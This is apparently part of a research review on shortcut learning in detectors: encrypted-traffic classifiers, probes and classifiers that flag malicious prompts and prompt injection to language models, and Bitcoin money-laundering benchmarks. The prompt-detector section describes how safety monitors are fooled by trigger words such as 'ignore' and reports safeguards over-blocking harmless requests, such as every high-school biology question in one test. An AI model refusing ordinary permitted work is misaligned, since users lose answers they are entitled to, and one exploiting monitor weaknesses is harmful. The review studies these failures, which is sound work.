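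Zhao and colleagues tested more directly what ET-BERT had learned by randomising the counters and timestamps in the test data. The accuracy of a model trained on randomly split packets fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. ET-BERT also reached 97.1% without any pretraining, which they take as a strong sign that the pretraining is mostly useless. But this run used the random split, where the shortcut is so easy that pretraining could hardly have helped, so the frozen scores are better evidence of whether pretraining is useful.

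Pcap-Encoder did well because its developers trained it to answer questions about packet headers, such as what the destination address is. When they removed the IP addresses, its macro-F1 with a frozen encoder fell from 63.7% to 13.0%, below the 24.0% that TrafficFormer scored with randomised addresses. LightGBM, the ensemble of decision trees, reached 82.4% with hand-picked header fields and 40.6% without the addresses. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which models receive the addresses. An address can help identify a website, but it stops being useful when the site moves to another address, and it can't by itself distinguish between the many sites that share an address on a large hosting network.

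### BiasSeeker

Randomising the counters required Zhao and colleagues to suspect them first. *Bias in the Shadows* introduces BiasSeeker, which searches a dataset for suspicious fields without using a classifier. It extracts every packet field and ranks the fields by adjusted mutual information with the label:

$$\text{AMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y) - E[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X), H(Y)\} - E[I(X;Y)]}$$

Here I(X;Y) measures how much the field X reduces uncertainty about the label Y, H is entropy, and E[I] is the value of I expected if the labels were shuffled. Without this correction, a field with a different value in nearly every packet would seem informative even if it were pure noise.

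A person then sorts the highest-ranked fields into three groups. Addresses, ports and website names may leak the label. Counters and timestamps have arbitrary starting values, but their differences between packets can be meaningful. Fields such as the TCP window size mostly reflect the state of the network. In one comparison of the same applications on a fast network and a slow, unreliable one, the distribution of window sizes changed far more than the distribution of packet lengths (a divergence of 2.36 against 0.06).

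The ranking covered 19 datasets. On six of them, the researchers also tested the suspicious fields by replacing them with zeros, random values or differences between neighbouring packets. The table gives some accuracies for NetMamba, which received the first five packets of each connection.

| Dataset | All fields | Addresses and ports set to zero | Sequence and acknowledgement numbers set to zero |
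|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (applications) | 94.7% | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| CSTNET-TLS 1.3 (18 of the websites) | 98.9% | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| ISCX VPN-nonVPN | 88.5% | 83.1% | 88.4% |
| Surfshark VPN | 96.2% | 94.1% | 85.7% |
| USTC-TFC (malware and ordinary applications) | 98.0% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| Ransomware | 39.1% | 28.7% | 41.4% |

These losses are much smaller than those Zhao and colleagues found. The data were split by connection from the start, so the counters could not link test packets to training packets. The researchers also changed only one group of fields at a time, so the models could still use the others. *Bias in the Shadows* reports that removing either addresses and ports or website names consistently lowered accuracy. This is true of addresses and ports, but NetMamba's accuracy rose slightly on three of the six datasets when the names were set to zero.

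On Surfshark VPN, removing the counters lowered NetMamba's score by 10.5 points but a decision tree's by only 1.4. A ranking based on the data alone cannot predict such differences between models. It can also miss fields that are informative only in combination. For example, if the label is 1 exactly when two binary fields differ, each field on its own may have no mutual information with the label, even though the two together determine it. BiasSeeker is therefore a good way to shorten the list of fields a person has to inspect, but a field it ranks low may still be spurious.

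### Which packets belong together?

Splitting the data by connection still leaves the same computers in both the training and test sets. *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of grouping the data. In its strictest test for whole connections, all connections started by the same machine stayed in the same set. The table shows macro-F1.

| Dataset | Model | Random connections | Split by initiating machine |
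|---|---|---|---|
| ISCX VPN-nonVPN | Linear model | 50.2% | 18.9% |
| ISCX VPN-nonVPN | YaTC | 78.3% | 23.2% |
| ISCX VPN-nonVPN | NetMamba | 72.6% | 23.6% |
| USTC-TFC | Linear model | 97.8% | 74.1% |
| USTC-TFC | YaTC | 99.1% | 75.2% |
| USTC-TFC | NetMamba | 98.7% | 75.4% |

On the first dataset, YaTC's lead over the linear model shrank from 28 points to 4, so most of its apparent advantage depended on having seen the same machines in training. But the stricter split may also make the task harder because, if only a few machines ran an application, holding some of them out leaves little variety to learn from.

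Yu and colleagues also varied the overlap in source addresses directly. Going from no overlap to complete overlap raised ET-BERT's accuracy on packets by 32 points, but by only about 8 after they masked addresses, ports and other identifiers. In another experiment, they varied the number of packets taken from each connection. With one packet per connection, a random split and a split by connection gave almost the same result, as the formula above predicts. With all packets, the random split gave results 17.8 points higher on ISCX VPN-nonVPN and 4.3 points higher on USTC-TFC.

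The right grouping depends on where the classifier will be used.

| Split | What training and test data can still share |
|---|---|
| Random packets | Connections, machines, servers and recording period |
| By connection | Machines, servers and recording period |
| By initiating machine | Servers and recording period |
| By time | Machines and servers |

A company that monitors its own computers may reasonably test a classifier on machines that appear in the training data, but the developer of a product for other networks should not. Payment data pose the same problem when one sender makes many transfers. Yu and colleagues recommend that researchers report both how they grouped the data and how much overlap remains, because readers cannot tell from a split's name how many addresses the training and test sets share.

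### Altering fields only in the test

As with the authorship classifiers, a drop in performance when only the test data is changed may be partly due to unfamiliar inputs. Yu and colleagues therefore also trained models on data altered in the same way. Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with a convolutional network in *Beyond Measurement Metrics*. The table combines these results with Zhao and colleagues' results for ET-BERT. All values are macro-F1.

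| Study | Model and dataset | Fields altered | Original | Altered in test only | Altered in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | ET-BERT, CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | Counters, timestamps | 96.8% | 15.4% | 48.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | ET-BERT, CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | IP addresses | 82.4% | 4.3% | 35.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | YaTC, USTC-TFC | IP addresses | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | NetMamba, USTC-TFC | IP addresses | 99.4% | 86.4% | 99.4% |
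| Cherepanov and colleagues | Convolutional network, ISCX VPN-nonVPN | Ports, counters | 93.7% | 45.9% | 91.2% |

For the last three models, retraining recovered nearly all of the loss. Yu and colleagues conclude that the loss for YaTC and NetMamba largely reflected unfamiliar inputs. The recovery shows that the models could perform nearly as well without the addresses, but not that the original versions ignored them, since retraining may have led them to use other features. Replacing the addresses with different ones for each connection caused almost the same loss as replacing them with zeros, so the zeros alone probably did not cause it.

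A good score after retraining doesn't prove that the model is sound either. ISCX VPN-nonVPN, the dataset in which missing headers revealed VPN sessions, has many other artefacts. On average, 87% of an application's combinations of source port, destination port and protocol occurred in no other application. Cherepanov and colleagues' tree ensemble, trained on just the two ports and the sequence number, reached 93.3% accuracy, almost the same as the convolutional network. *FlowCLIP* (Choi, 2026) cites an analysis that found 98.9% of the dataset is unencrypted, which also makes it a strange test of encrypted traffic classification.

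### What pretrained models can still learn

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about pretraining in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*. They removed unencrypted connections from the ISCX data, masked addresses and ports, and split the data by connection. They first measured how well one byte predicts another. The mutual information was close to zero in the encrypted parts, but neighbouring bytes in the visible protocol fields were clearly related.

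They then scrambled parts of the first five recorded packets of each CSTNET connection. Their own model, AlignTraffic, was 90.4% accurate on the original data. Scrambling the contents of the last four packets lowered this only to 89.0%, but scrambling the first packet alone lowered it to 61.1%. The first packet often contains the server's part of the handshake, which is partly readable. The model therefore seems to learn from the plain text and the packet headers, and hardly at all from the encrypted content.

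This plain text describes how a server has set up its encryption. It could be a legitimate clue to a website's identity, but it may change when the operator updates the server, and sites with the same hosting company may share it.

Liu and colleagues also found flaws in the earlier pretraining tasks. ET-BERT's tokens overlap, so the bytes a, b, c and d become ab, bc and cd. When bc is masked, the model can usually copy b from the previous token and c from the next. YaTC is trained to minimise squared error, which treats bytes as quantities. If a masked byte is equally likely to be 0 or 200, the prediction with the lowest expected error is 100, a value the byte never takes.

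They tested the first point by building ByteBERT, which resembles ET-BERT but predicts single bytes. With a frozen encoder, ByteBERT reached a macro-F1 of 48.9% on CSTNET, compared with 11.5% for ET-BERT. Poor pretraining tasks therefore explain part of the weak results that Zhao and colleagues found. AlignTraffic combines ByteBERT with a second model that learns to group bytes. The table compares AlignTraffic's macro-F1 after fine-tuning with that of ET-BERT and the best of three tree ensembles.

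| Task | Tree ensembles | ET-BERT | AlignTraffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSTNET, first five packets | 58.5% | 60.0% | 89.2% |
| ISCX without VPN, first five packets | 69.1% | 56.9% | 83.9% |
| CSTNET, single packets | 63.7% | 16.2% | 25.0% |
| Tor, single packets | 3.2% | 19.3% | 25.8% |

AlignTraffic was clearly better than the trees when it received the start of a connection, but much worse on single CSTNET packets, most of which contain little besides encrypted data. No model did well on Tor, which wraps traffic in further layers of encryption.

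Liu and colleagues did not separate machines or recording periods in the public datasets, so some shortcuts may remain. They also trained AlignTraffic on private traffic from one region and tested it in two Chinese cities, where it beat an industrial baseline by 1.0 point of accuracy in Beijing and 6.1 points in Xi'an. These results are better evidence than the public benchmarks that the model learned features that transfer, although its advantage was smaller.

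### Simple flow statistics

A classifier can use only the sizes, times and directions of packets, without reading their bytes. *When Simple Model Just Works* (Jerabek, Luxemburk et al., 2025) tested such a classifier on 12 datasets. The classifier gives each connection the label of the most similar one in the training data, comparing at most the first 30 packets that contain data. After some tuning, it beat the best published result on two datasets of mobile apps and came within 0.1 points of it on CIC-IDS-2017. It did worse on larger collections of real traffic, with an accuracy of 92.3% against 97.2% on one and 72.9% against 80.9% on another.

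Looking up the nearest example succeeds partly because the data is repetitive. Removing connections with identical sequences of packet sizes and directions would shrink half of Jerabek and colleagues' datasets to less than half their size. Even when a dataset is split by connection, such duplicates can end up in both the training and test sets. Not every match is a shortcut, because apps really do send the same requests repeatedly. But a benchmark full of duplicates cannot show whether a complicated model is better than looking up the nearest example.

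The best kind of input also varies between tasks. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) reports that bytes were more useful for classifying weakly encrypted malware traffic, and packet sequences for strongly encrypted website visits.

Choi's FlowCLIP also uses only packet sizes, times and directions, but feeds them to a transformer pretrained to match connections with domain names. Choi trained it on one week of traffic from an internet provider and tested it on the next three weeks, with 1,915 classes of domain names. In the first test week, its accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 71.2% for a nearest-neighbour classifier. Two weeks later the figures were 69.6% and 68.2%, so FlowCLIP had lost most of its advantage in accuracy. It was still better at recognising rare classes, with a macro-F1 of 39.2% against 25.1%. The same transformer trained directly on the labels, without pretraining, had an even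 higher macro-F1, at 44.3%.

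## Detectors of malicious prompts to language models

Unlike a classifier of encrypted traffic, a detector of malicious prompts can use every word of its input, and it can easily learn to rely on some of those words as shortcuts. Companies that offer large language models use such detectors to flag misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and to catch *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other text that the model will process for someone else. If a detector flags a harmless request by mistake, the user gets a refusal or a worse answer.

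### Text classifiers and probes

Some detectors are separate models that take the text of a prompt as input. Others are *probes*, small classifiers trained on the activations of the language model they protect. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, the activations, for every token. A simple probe takes the activations h of one token, often the last, and calculates the probability that the prompt is malicious:

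$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets only the weights w and the constant b and leaves the language model unchanged. Running a probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations. Developers also hope that the activations represent what a request means, so that a probe can respond to harmfulness rather than to particular words.

### Probes trained on two datasets

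Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) questioned this hope in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on up to 500 prompts from each of two sets, one malicious and one harmless. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two sets.

A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, mostly scored above 95% on the same task. Like the simple baselines for vulnerability detection, it shows that a classifier can do well on the benchmark without understanding the text. Even probes on the model's first layer, where little processing has taken place, reached 94% to 98%.

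Wang and colleagues then tested probes on datasets not used in training. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of the malicious prompts and flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless ones. Grammar may be part of the reason, since the harmless training set, Alpaca, consists largely of instructions, while one of the malicious sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions. Probes trained on this pair caught at most 15% of the malicious prompts in the new datasets, which are mostly instructions.

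To find out what the probes responded to, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then reworded the resulting harmless prompts to change their sentence patterns. The table shows how many harmless prompts the probes wrongly flagged.

| Model | Source of the prompts | Harmful words replaced | Also reworded |
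|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0% |

The probes evidently relied on how malicious prompts are phrased, but it is less clear which patterns mattered, because rewording changes many things at once. An earlier OpenAI model wrote most of Alpaca, so GPT-4o's style may itself have made the prompts look harmless. The probes also reacted to individual words, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of the XSTest questions that are harmless but contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

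Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The models could therefore make the distinction that the probes had failed to learn. Wang and colleagues consider superficial learning inherent to probing, but their training data could explain it equally well. When all the malicious prompts come from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, a prompt's source predicts its label, just as the app store predicted whether an Android app was labeled malware.

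### Harmless requests with suspicious words

Separate text classifiers have the same weakness. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces a test set called NotInject to measure it. Li and Liu looked for words, such as "ignore", that rank much higher by frequency in prompt injections than in ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words. The language model used the remaining words to write 339 harmless prompts, 113 each with one, two and three of them, so any prompt that a classifier flags is a false positive.

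The four open detectors that Li and Liu tested flagged more than 40% of the harmless prompts in the NotInject dataset. One classified the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an attack. To check their own detector for bias against particular tokens, Li and Liu submitted every token in its vocabulary separately. They then retrained it with 1,000 harmless texts built from the tokens it had flagged. The retrained detector's average accuracy on attacks, ordinary prompts and NotInject was above 83%.

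Many newer models do far better on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for its own LLaDA-Guard or Google's ShieldGemma. With three trigger words in the prompt, the false alarm rate was 0.9% for Llama Guard 3, 2.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 3.5% for Qwen3Guard. Granite did worst, and its rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. One false alarm in a group of 113 prompts is 0.9%, so small differences mean little.

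A detector that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score on NotInject, so the score has to be read together with the share of attacks the detector finds. A change that increases this share can also cause more false alarms. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding one more detector to a rule-based system raised its false alarms from 3 to 13 of NotInject's 339 prompts.

Detectors also raise false alarms for reasons other than trigger words. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes a detector that often mistook text about instructions or security for an attack. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a fine-tuned classifier flagged 72% of harmless text when it was wrapped in JSON and 92% when it began with something resembling an official instruction.

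### Training on many datasets

If probes fail because their training data come from too few sources, adding sources should help. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, merged two of the datasets, and trained each probe on all datasets but one. The table compares the results on the omitted dataset with those of Wang and colleagues, who used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their two figures are for probes trained with BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions, respectively.

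| Test set absent from training | Two training datasets (Wang and colleagues) | 16 training datasets (Fomin) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, malicious prompts caught | 42% and 15% | 91% |
| HarmBench, malicious prompts caught | 29% and 8% | 43% |
| Dolly, harmless prompts flagged | 14% and 6% | 0.4% |

The studies differ in other details, and some of Fomin's training datasets resemble the omitted one. Still, the comparison suggests that narrow training data caused much of the failure Wang and colleagues found.

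The probe still did not generalise fully, as its AUC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on held-out datasets. Its false-alarm rate also varied with the source. It flagged 2% of the prompts in one harmless collection, 8% in another and 17% of the emails from the energy company Enron.

Fomin suspected that probes recognise which dataset a prompt comes from. Eleven of the 17 datasets each contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, and a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the language model's activations with 89% accuracy. But when Fomin removed 14 dataset-dependent features from a more interpretable version of the probe, its AUC changed by only 0.1 points. Other features may have carried the same information, and Fomin does not claim that these features caused the gap.

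The probe was nevertheless competitive with existing products. It detected 53% of the injections planted in outside text, with false alarms on 3.7% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard detected 27% with 3.0% false alarms, and Prompt Guard 2 detected 37% with only 0.4% false alarms. Llama Guard was much better on openly harmful requests, detecting 97% of them compared with the probe's 65%.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improved such probes by using the model's ability to classify a prompt when asked. They appended a short instruction to classify the user's message and gave the probe the activations at the end of that instruction, so the model did not have to write an answer. On held-out datasets, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, whose probe had little room to improve. Calling the classes "A" and "B" worked about as well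 as "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement did not depend on mentioning attacks. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

For HarmBench, the instruction raised the AUC on Llama from 0.81 to 0.91. Even at 0.81, the probe usually ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones, although Fomin's similar probe caught only 43% of the malicious prompts. A low detection rate on new data can therefore be partly due to the threshold.

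### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on realistic traffic. Such requests resemble ordinary security work, so they included harmless security questions written to look suspicious. They also took the ordinary training prompts from one Google product and the ordinary test prompts from another. The table shows the share of harmless inputs that were flagged.

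| Detector | Ordinary coding prompts | Security questions | Security conversations | Very long coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% |

The 82.1% has a simple explanation. If each token has a small probability q of receiving a misleadingly high score, and the scores are independent, a harmless prompt with n tokens contains at least one with probability

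$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If q is one in a million, this is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 59% for one of 900,000, about the length of the long prompts in the test. The selected probe instead averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a single odd token has less effect. It was trained only on short prompts but flagged only 1.2% of the long ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also average over neighbouring tokens for this reason.

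The selected probe missed 8.6% of short, direct requests for help with attacks. Its false alarms on security questions resulted partly from how Kramár and colleagues set the threshold, since they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily. The percentages for security topics are imprecise because they imply samples of only 149 questions and 61 conversations. Sending the 8% of prompts that the probe classified least confidently to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower estimated error than using either model alone, though the uncertainty was large. Google now uses probes informed by this work in its Gemini products.

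A probe also needs to be checked whenever its language model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates can shift the false alarm rate while the AUC barely moves. For example, if the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution and the threshold lies 3.09 standard deviations above their mean, the false alarm rate is 0.1%. If an update then raises all scores, including those of malicious prompts, by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to almost 0.5%, but the ranking and the AUC stay the same. Measuring the false alarm rate again on trusted harmless prompts would reveal the change.

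### Wrongly blocked requests in deployed products

Anthropic uses a probe to screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines the probe with a separate classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, down from 0.38% with the previous system.

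A low average false-alarm rate over all traffic can hide a high rate for a small group of queries. If one harmless query in 1,000 concerned sensitive chemistry and all the false alarms fell on those queries, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that half of the chemistry queries were refused.

Claude Fable 5 is an example of how uneven the burden can be. When the model launched in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test published under a pseudonym that month, submitted 120 harmless exam questions, and the safeguards blocked 43. They blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. They also blocked 11 of the 15 on virology, but with so few questions, the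 difference from high-school biology may be due to chance.

Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, though this breadth could look like a detector reacting to biological vocabulary. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company considered the possible harm catastrophic. Anthropic later rewrote the rules that define permitted content and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85%. Research in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

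In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in the company's coding tool than with the earlier safeguards. Part of this reduction comes from a policy change that now lets users search for software vulnerabilities, so it does not measure accuracy alone. According to Anthropic, the system was still more likely to intervene than the safeguards of the less capable Claude Opus 5. The 60% reduction is relative and does not give the share of harmless requests that the safeguards still block.

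Anthropic calls the harmless requests it blocks out of caution a "safety margin". It says its cybersecurity classifiers are not meant to block uses such as debugging, log analysis and questions about historical vulnerabilities. A blocked request usually goes to a less capable model, so the user may still get an answer. If users turn this switching off, the conversation pauses, and Anthropic charges for some requests blocked before any output, including those stopped by the biology classifier. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

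## Money laundering and payment fraud detectors

Criminals launder money by passing it through a series of transfers until its origin is hard to trace, and banks and cryptocurrency exchanges have to look for such transfers. Researchers mostly test laundering detectors on Bitcoin transactions, because Bitcoin's ledger is public, and many test fraud detectors on simulated payments. Some of these detectors have scored almost perfectly by recognising who sent the money or by relying on a quirk of the simulator.

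### How the Bitcoin benchmarks get their labels

A Bitcoin address works roughly like an account number, except that anyone can create as many as they like. The ledger shows every transfer between addresses but not who owns them. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, links addresses to exchanges, scams, dark-web markets and other organisations. *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Elliptic dataset of 203,769 transactions, which uses these links to label 4,545 transactions as illicit and 42,019 as licit. Each label reflects the category of the entity that initiated the transaction. *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network* (Elmougy and Liu, 2023) presents Elliptic++, which keeps these labels and adds the 822,942 addresses involved.

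Bellei, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a different task with the Elliptic2 dataset in *The Shape of Money Laundering*. Each node in the dataset is a cluster of addresses that Elliptic believes belong to one person or organisation. Bellei and colleagues followed the money from labelled clusters for up to six steps and classified each path by the clusters at its two ends.

| Path | Label | What the classifier has to judge |
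|---|---|---|
| Dark-web market → X → Y → exchange | Suspicious | X, Y and the transfers between them |
| Exchange → V → W → exchange | Licit | V, W and the transfers between them |

Bellei and colleagues assume that money is probably being laundered if it travels from a criminal to a legitimate service without changing hands. The classifier judges a subgraph that contains only the unlabelled clusters between the sender and the receiver, fewer than four on average. Of the 121,810 labelled subgraphs, 2,763 (2.3%) are suspicious. The researchers hoped that detectors would learn the characteristic "shapes" of laundering. But the receiver is licit in both classes, so the label depends on the sender, which lies just outside the subgraph.

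The usual measure on this benchmark is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the share of positives in the data, here about 0.023. The best model Bellei and colleagues tested, a graph neural network called GLASS, reached 0.208. A graph neural network computes a description of each node by repeatedly combining it with the descriptions of its neighbours.

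Later that year, *Identifying Money Laundering Subgraphs on the Blockchain* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reported 0.974 for a network called RevClassify. Part of the increase came from features that Bellei and colleagues had left out to save memory, since GLASS rose to 0.816 when Song and colleagues included them. RevClassify's input describes only a subgraph's senders and receivers, so the network cannot have learned the shape of the transfers between them.

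Song and colleagues had noticed the labelling rule, but thought it could reveal the hidden labels of only a small fraction of clusters. This is true across the dataset's 49 million clusters, but the few whose labels can be recovered include most of the important senders.

### Looking up the sender

Uddin (2026), in *Who Sent It or How It Moved?*, tested how well a lookup table could classify Elliptic2 subgraphs without any learning. The table records the share of each sender's subgraphs in the training data that were suspicious. It scores a new subgraph by the highest share among its senders, using a default value for senders absent from the training data. If a scam sent funds into 30 subgraphs and a random split put 24 of them in the training data, the table would flag the other six without any analysis of the transfers.

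The table shows PR-AUC on the usual random split and on a split that holds out senders. The gradient boosting models are tree ensembles, and RevClassify is a deep network that Uddin rebuilt from its published description.

| Model | Information used | Random split | Senders held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | None | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| Lookup | Senders' past record | 0.954 | 0.413 |
| Gradient boosting | All 456 features | 0.975 | 0.746 |
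| Gradient boosting | Sender features | 0.969 | 0.749 |
| Gradient boosting | Transfers, subgraph and receivers | 0.619 | 0.186 |
| RevClassify, rebuilt | Senders and receivers | 0.966 | 0.623 |
| The same architecture | Receivers | 0.126 | 0.074 |

On the random split, the lookup comes within 0.021 of the best model. It works because 91% of the suspicious test subgraphs had a sender that had already fed a suspicious subgraph in training. RevClassify's architecture is almost useless without sender information.

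A model given the transfers and receivers scores 0.619 on the random split, far above chance, but only 0.186 when the senders are new. Perhaps subgraphs fed by the same source resemble one another, so the model can recognise the source indirectly rather than a general shape of laundering. The lower score is still about six times the chance level, so the transfers contain some signal that carries over to new criminals, but not much.

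### A new shortcut in the stricter split

Holding out senders is difficult because large exchanges link almost the whole dataset into one group if subgraphs that share a sender must stay together. The ten busiest senders alone appear in 46% of the subgraphs. Uddin therefore allowed 179 busy senders to appear on both sides of the split and kept each of the others to one side. This cut the share of suspicious test subgraphs with a known suspicious sender from 91% to 6.5%.

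The split itself creates a shortcut. Licit money mostly comes from large services that also appear in the training data, while suspicious money comes from smaller clusters that the split keeps out of training. Ranking subgraphs by the share of their senders that are absent from training gives a PR-AUC of 0.462. In a stricter version, no suspicious test subgraph had any sender from the training data, yet the lookup still scored 0.866. It gave exchanges seen in training low scores and all other senders the default value, which put most of the suspicious subgraphs at the top. A group-disjoint split therefore does not rule out shortcuts, and its scores should be reported with a baseline of this kind.

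The full model's 0.746 is an average over 20 such splits, and the results ranged from about 3 to 78 times the chance level, depending on which large criminal sources were in the test data. Sender features alone did just as well. These features describe a sender, for example by its size and number of transactions, without identifying it, so the models seem to have learned what kind of organisation tends to be criminal rather than how laundered money moves. This is still more useful than memorising individual senders.

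Uddin cites an independent 2026 study in which Buu and Kim trained a different kind of detector on Elliptic2. They reported an average precision, which estimates the area under the precision-recall curve, of 0.966, but noted that 97% of their test subgraphs shared at least one participant with the training data. When they split the data so that no participant appeared in both sets, average precision fell to 0.673. *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) describes an older Bitcoin model that also benefited from knowledge of identities. Its F1 was 0.9973 with three features derived from known exchanges and 0.8200 without them.

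### Why the same rule did less harm in Elliptic++

Elliptic++ also takes its transaction labels from the sender, so a model trained on it might use the same shortcut. Uddin trained gradient boosting on only the past record of each sending address and got a PR-AUC of 0.340, compared with 0.986 for the full set of transaction features.

The two benchmarks contain different shares of positives, so their PR-AUC values are not directly comparable. Uddin also reports the *normalised lift*, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. With π as the share of positives,

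$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{PR-AUC} - \pi}{1 - \pi}$$

In Elliptic++, 9.76% of the labelled transactions are illicit, so the lift of the sender's record is (0.340 − 0.0976) / (1 − 0.0976) ≈ 0.27. The table gives the corresponding figures for both benchmarks.

| Normalised lift | Elliptic2 | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|
| Senders' record, random split | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Full model, random split | 0.97 | 0.98 |
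| Model without sender features, senders held out | 0.16 | 0.87 |

The difference arises because a sender in Elliptic2 is a whole organisation, which may send funds into thousands of subgraphs, while a sender in Elliptic++ is a single address. Many Bitcoin users create a new address for each payment. Only 47% of the test transactions had a sending address that also appeared as a sender in the labelled training data, so the rest had no record to look up. Adding the record to the full model raised its PR-AUC by less than 0.004.

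Uddin calls the shortcut in Elliptic++ negligible. This seems right for individual addresses, but he did not group them into organisations, and a model might still recognise a criminal with a hundred addresses by habits that show up in all of them. With held-out senders, the full model scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on three splits but only 0.75 and 0.78 on the other two, and Uddin did not establish why.

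### What the undisclosed features contained

Weber and colleagues gave each transaction 166 features but did not publish exact definitions, to protect Elliptic's intellectual property. They described 94 features as local information about the transaction and 72 as summaries of neighbouring transactions. They also rescaled the values. In *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026) worked out what most of the features meant.

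They first noticed that every feature except the time step had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This suggested the standard transformation z = (x − μ)/σ, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. It preserves differences up to a constant factor:

$$z_1 - z_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sigma}$$

If a feature is a count, the smallest gap between two of its rescaled values usually corresponds to a difference of one. Suppose the rescaled values for three transactions are −0.20, −0.15 and 0.05. The smallest gap is 0.05, so the second transaction's count is one higher than the first's, and the third's is five higher than the first's. Another researcher had already matched 99.5% of the transactions to the public ledger, so Šafář and colleagues could look for a property of the real transactions that varied in the same way. They identified 91 of the 94 local features and 60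 of the 72 others. When they recalculated these features from the ledger, the values agreed exactly.

Only 21 of the "local" features describe the transaction itself. Nearly all the others describe the addresses involved, for example how much money they have ever received and how long they have been in use. Elliptic calculated these statistics at a single moment, more than a year after the last transaction in the dataset.

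The dataset lists an address's full lifetime with each of its transactions, including the time after the transaction, so a model tested on it has information that an investigator would not have had at the time. For example, a scam and an exchange might open addresses on the same day, with the scam using its address for a week and the exchange using its own for three years. Nobody could tell the two apart by age on that first day, but the dataset already shows different lifetimes. The same statistics are attached to every transaction of an address, so a model can recognise an address from the training data by its numbers. Šafář and colleagues also found a smaller leak, because Elliptic had calculated the means and standard deviations from the training and test data together.

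This weakens one of Uddin's comparisons. He describes the local features as free of address information and takes their strong performance on new senders as evidence that a transaction's own content generalises. Holding out sending addresses prevents a model from recognising them, but the features still contain the later history of both sender and receiver. It is unclear how much of the 0.87 would remain if the model used only the 21 features that are actually local.

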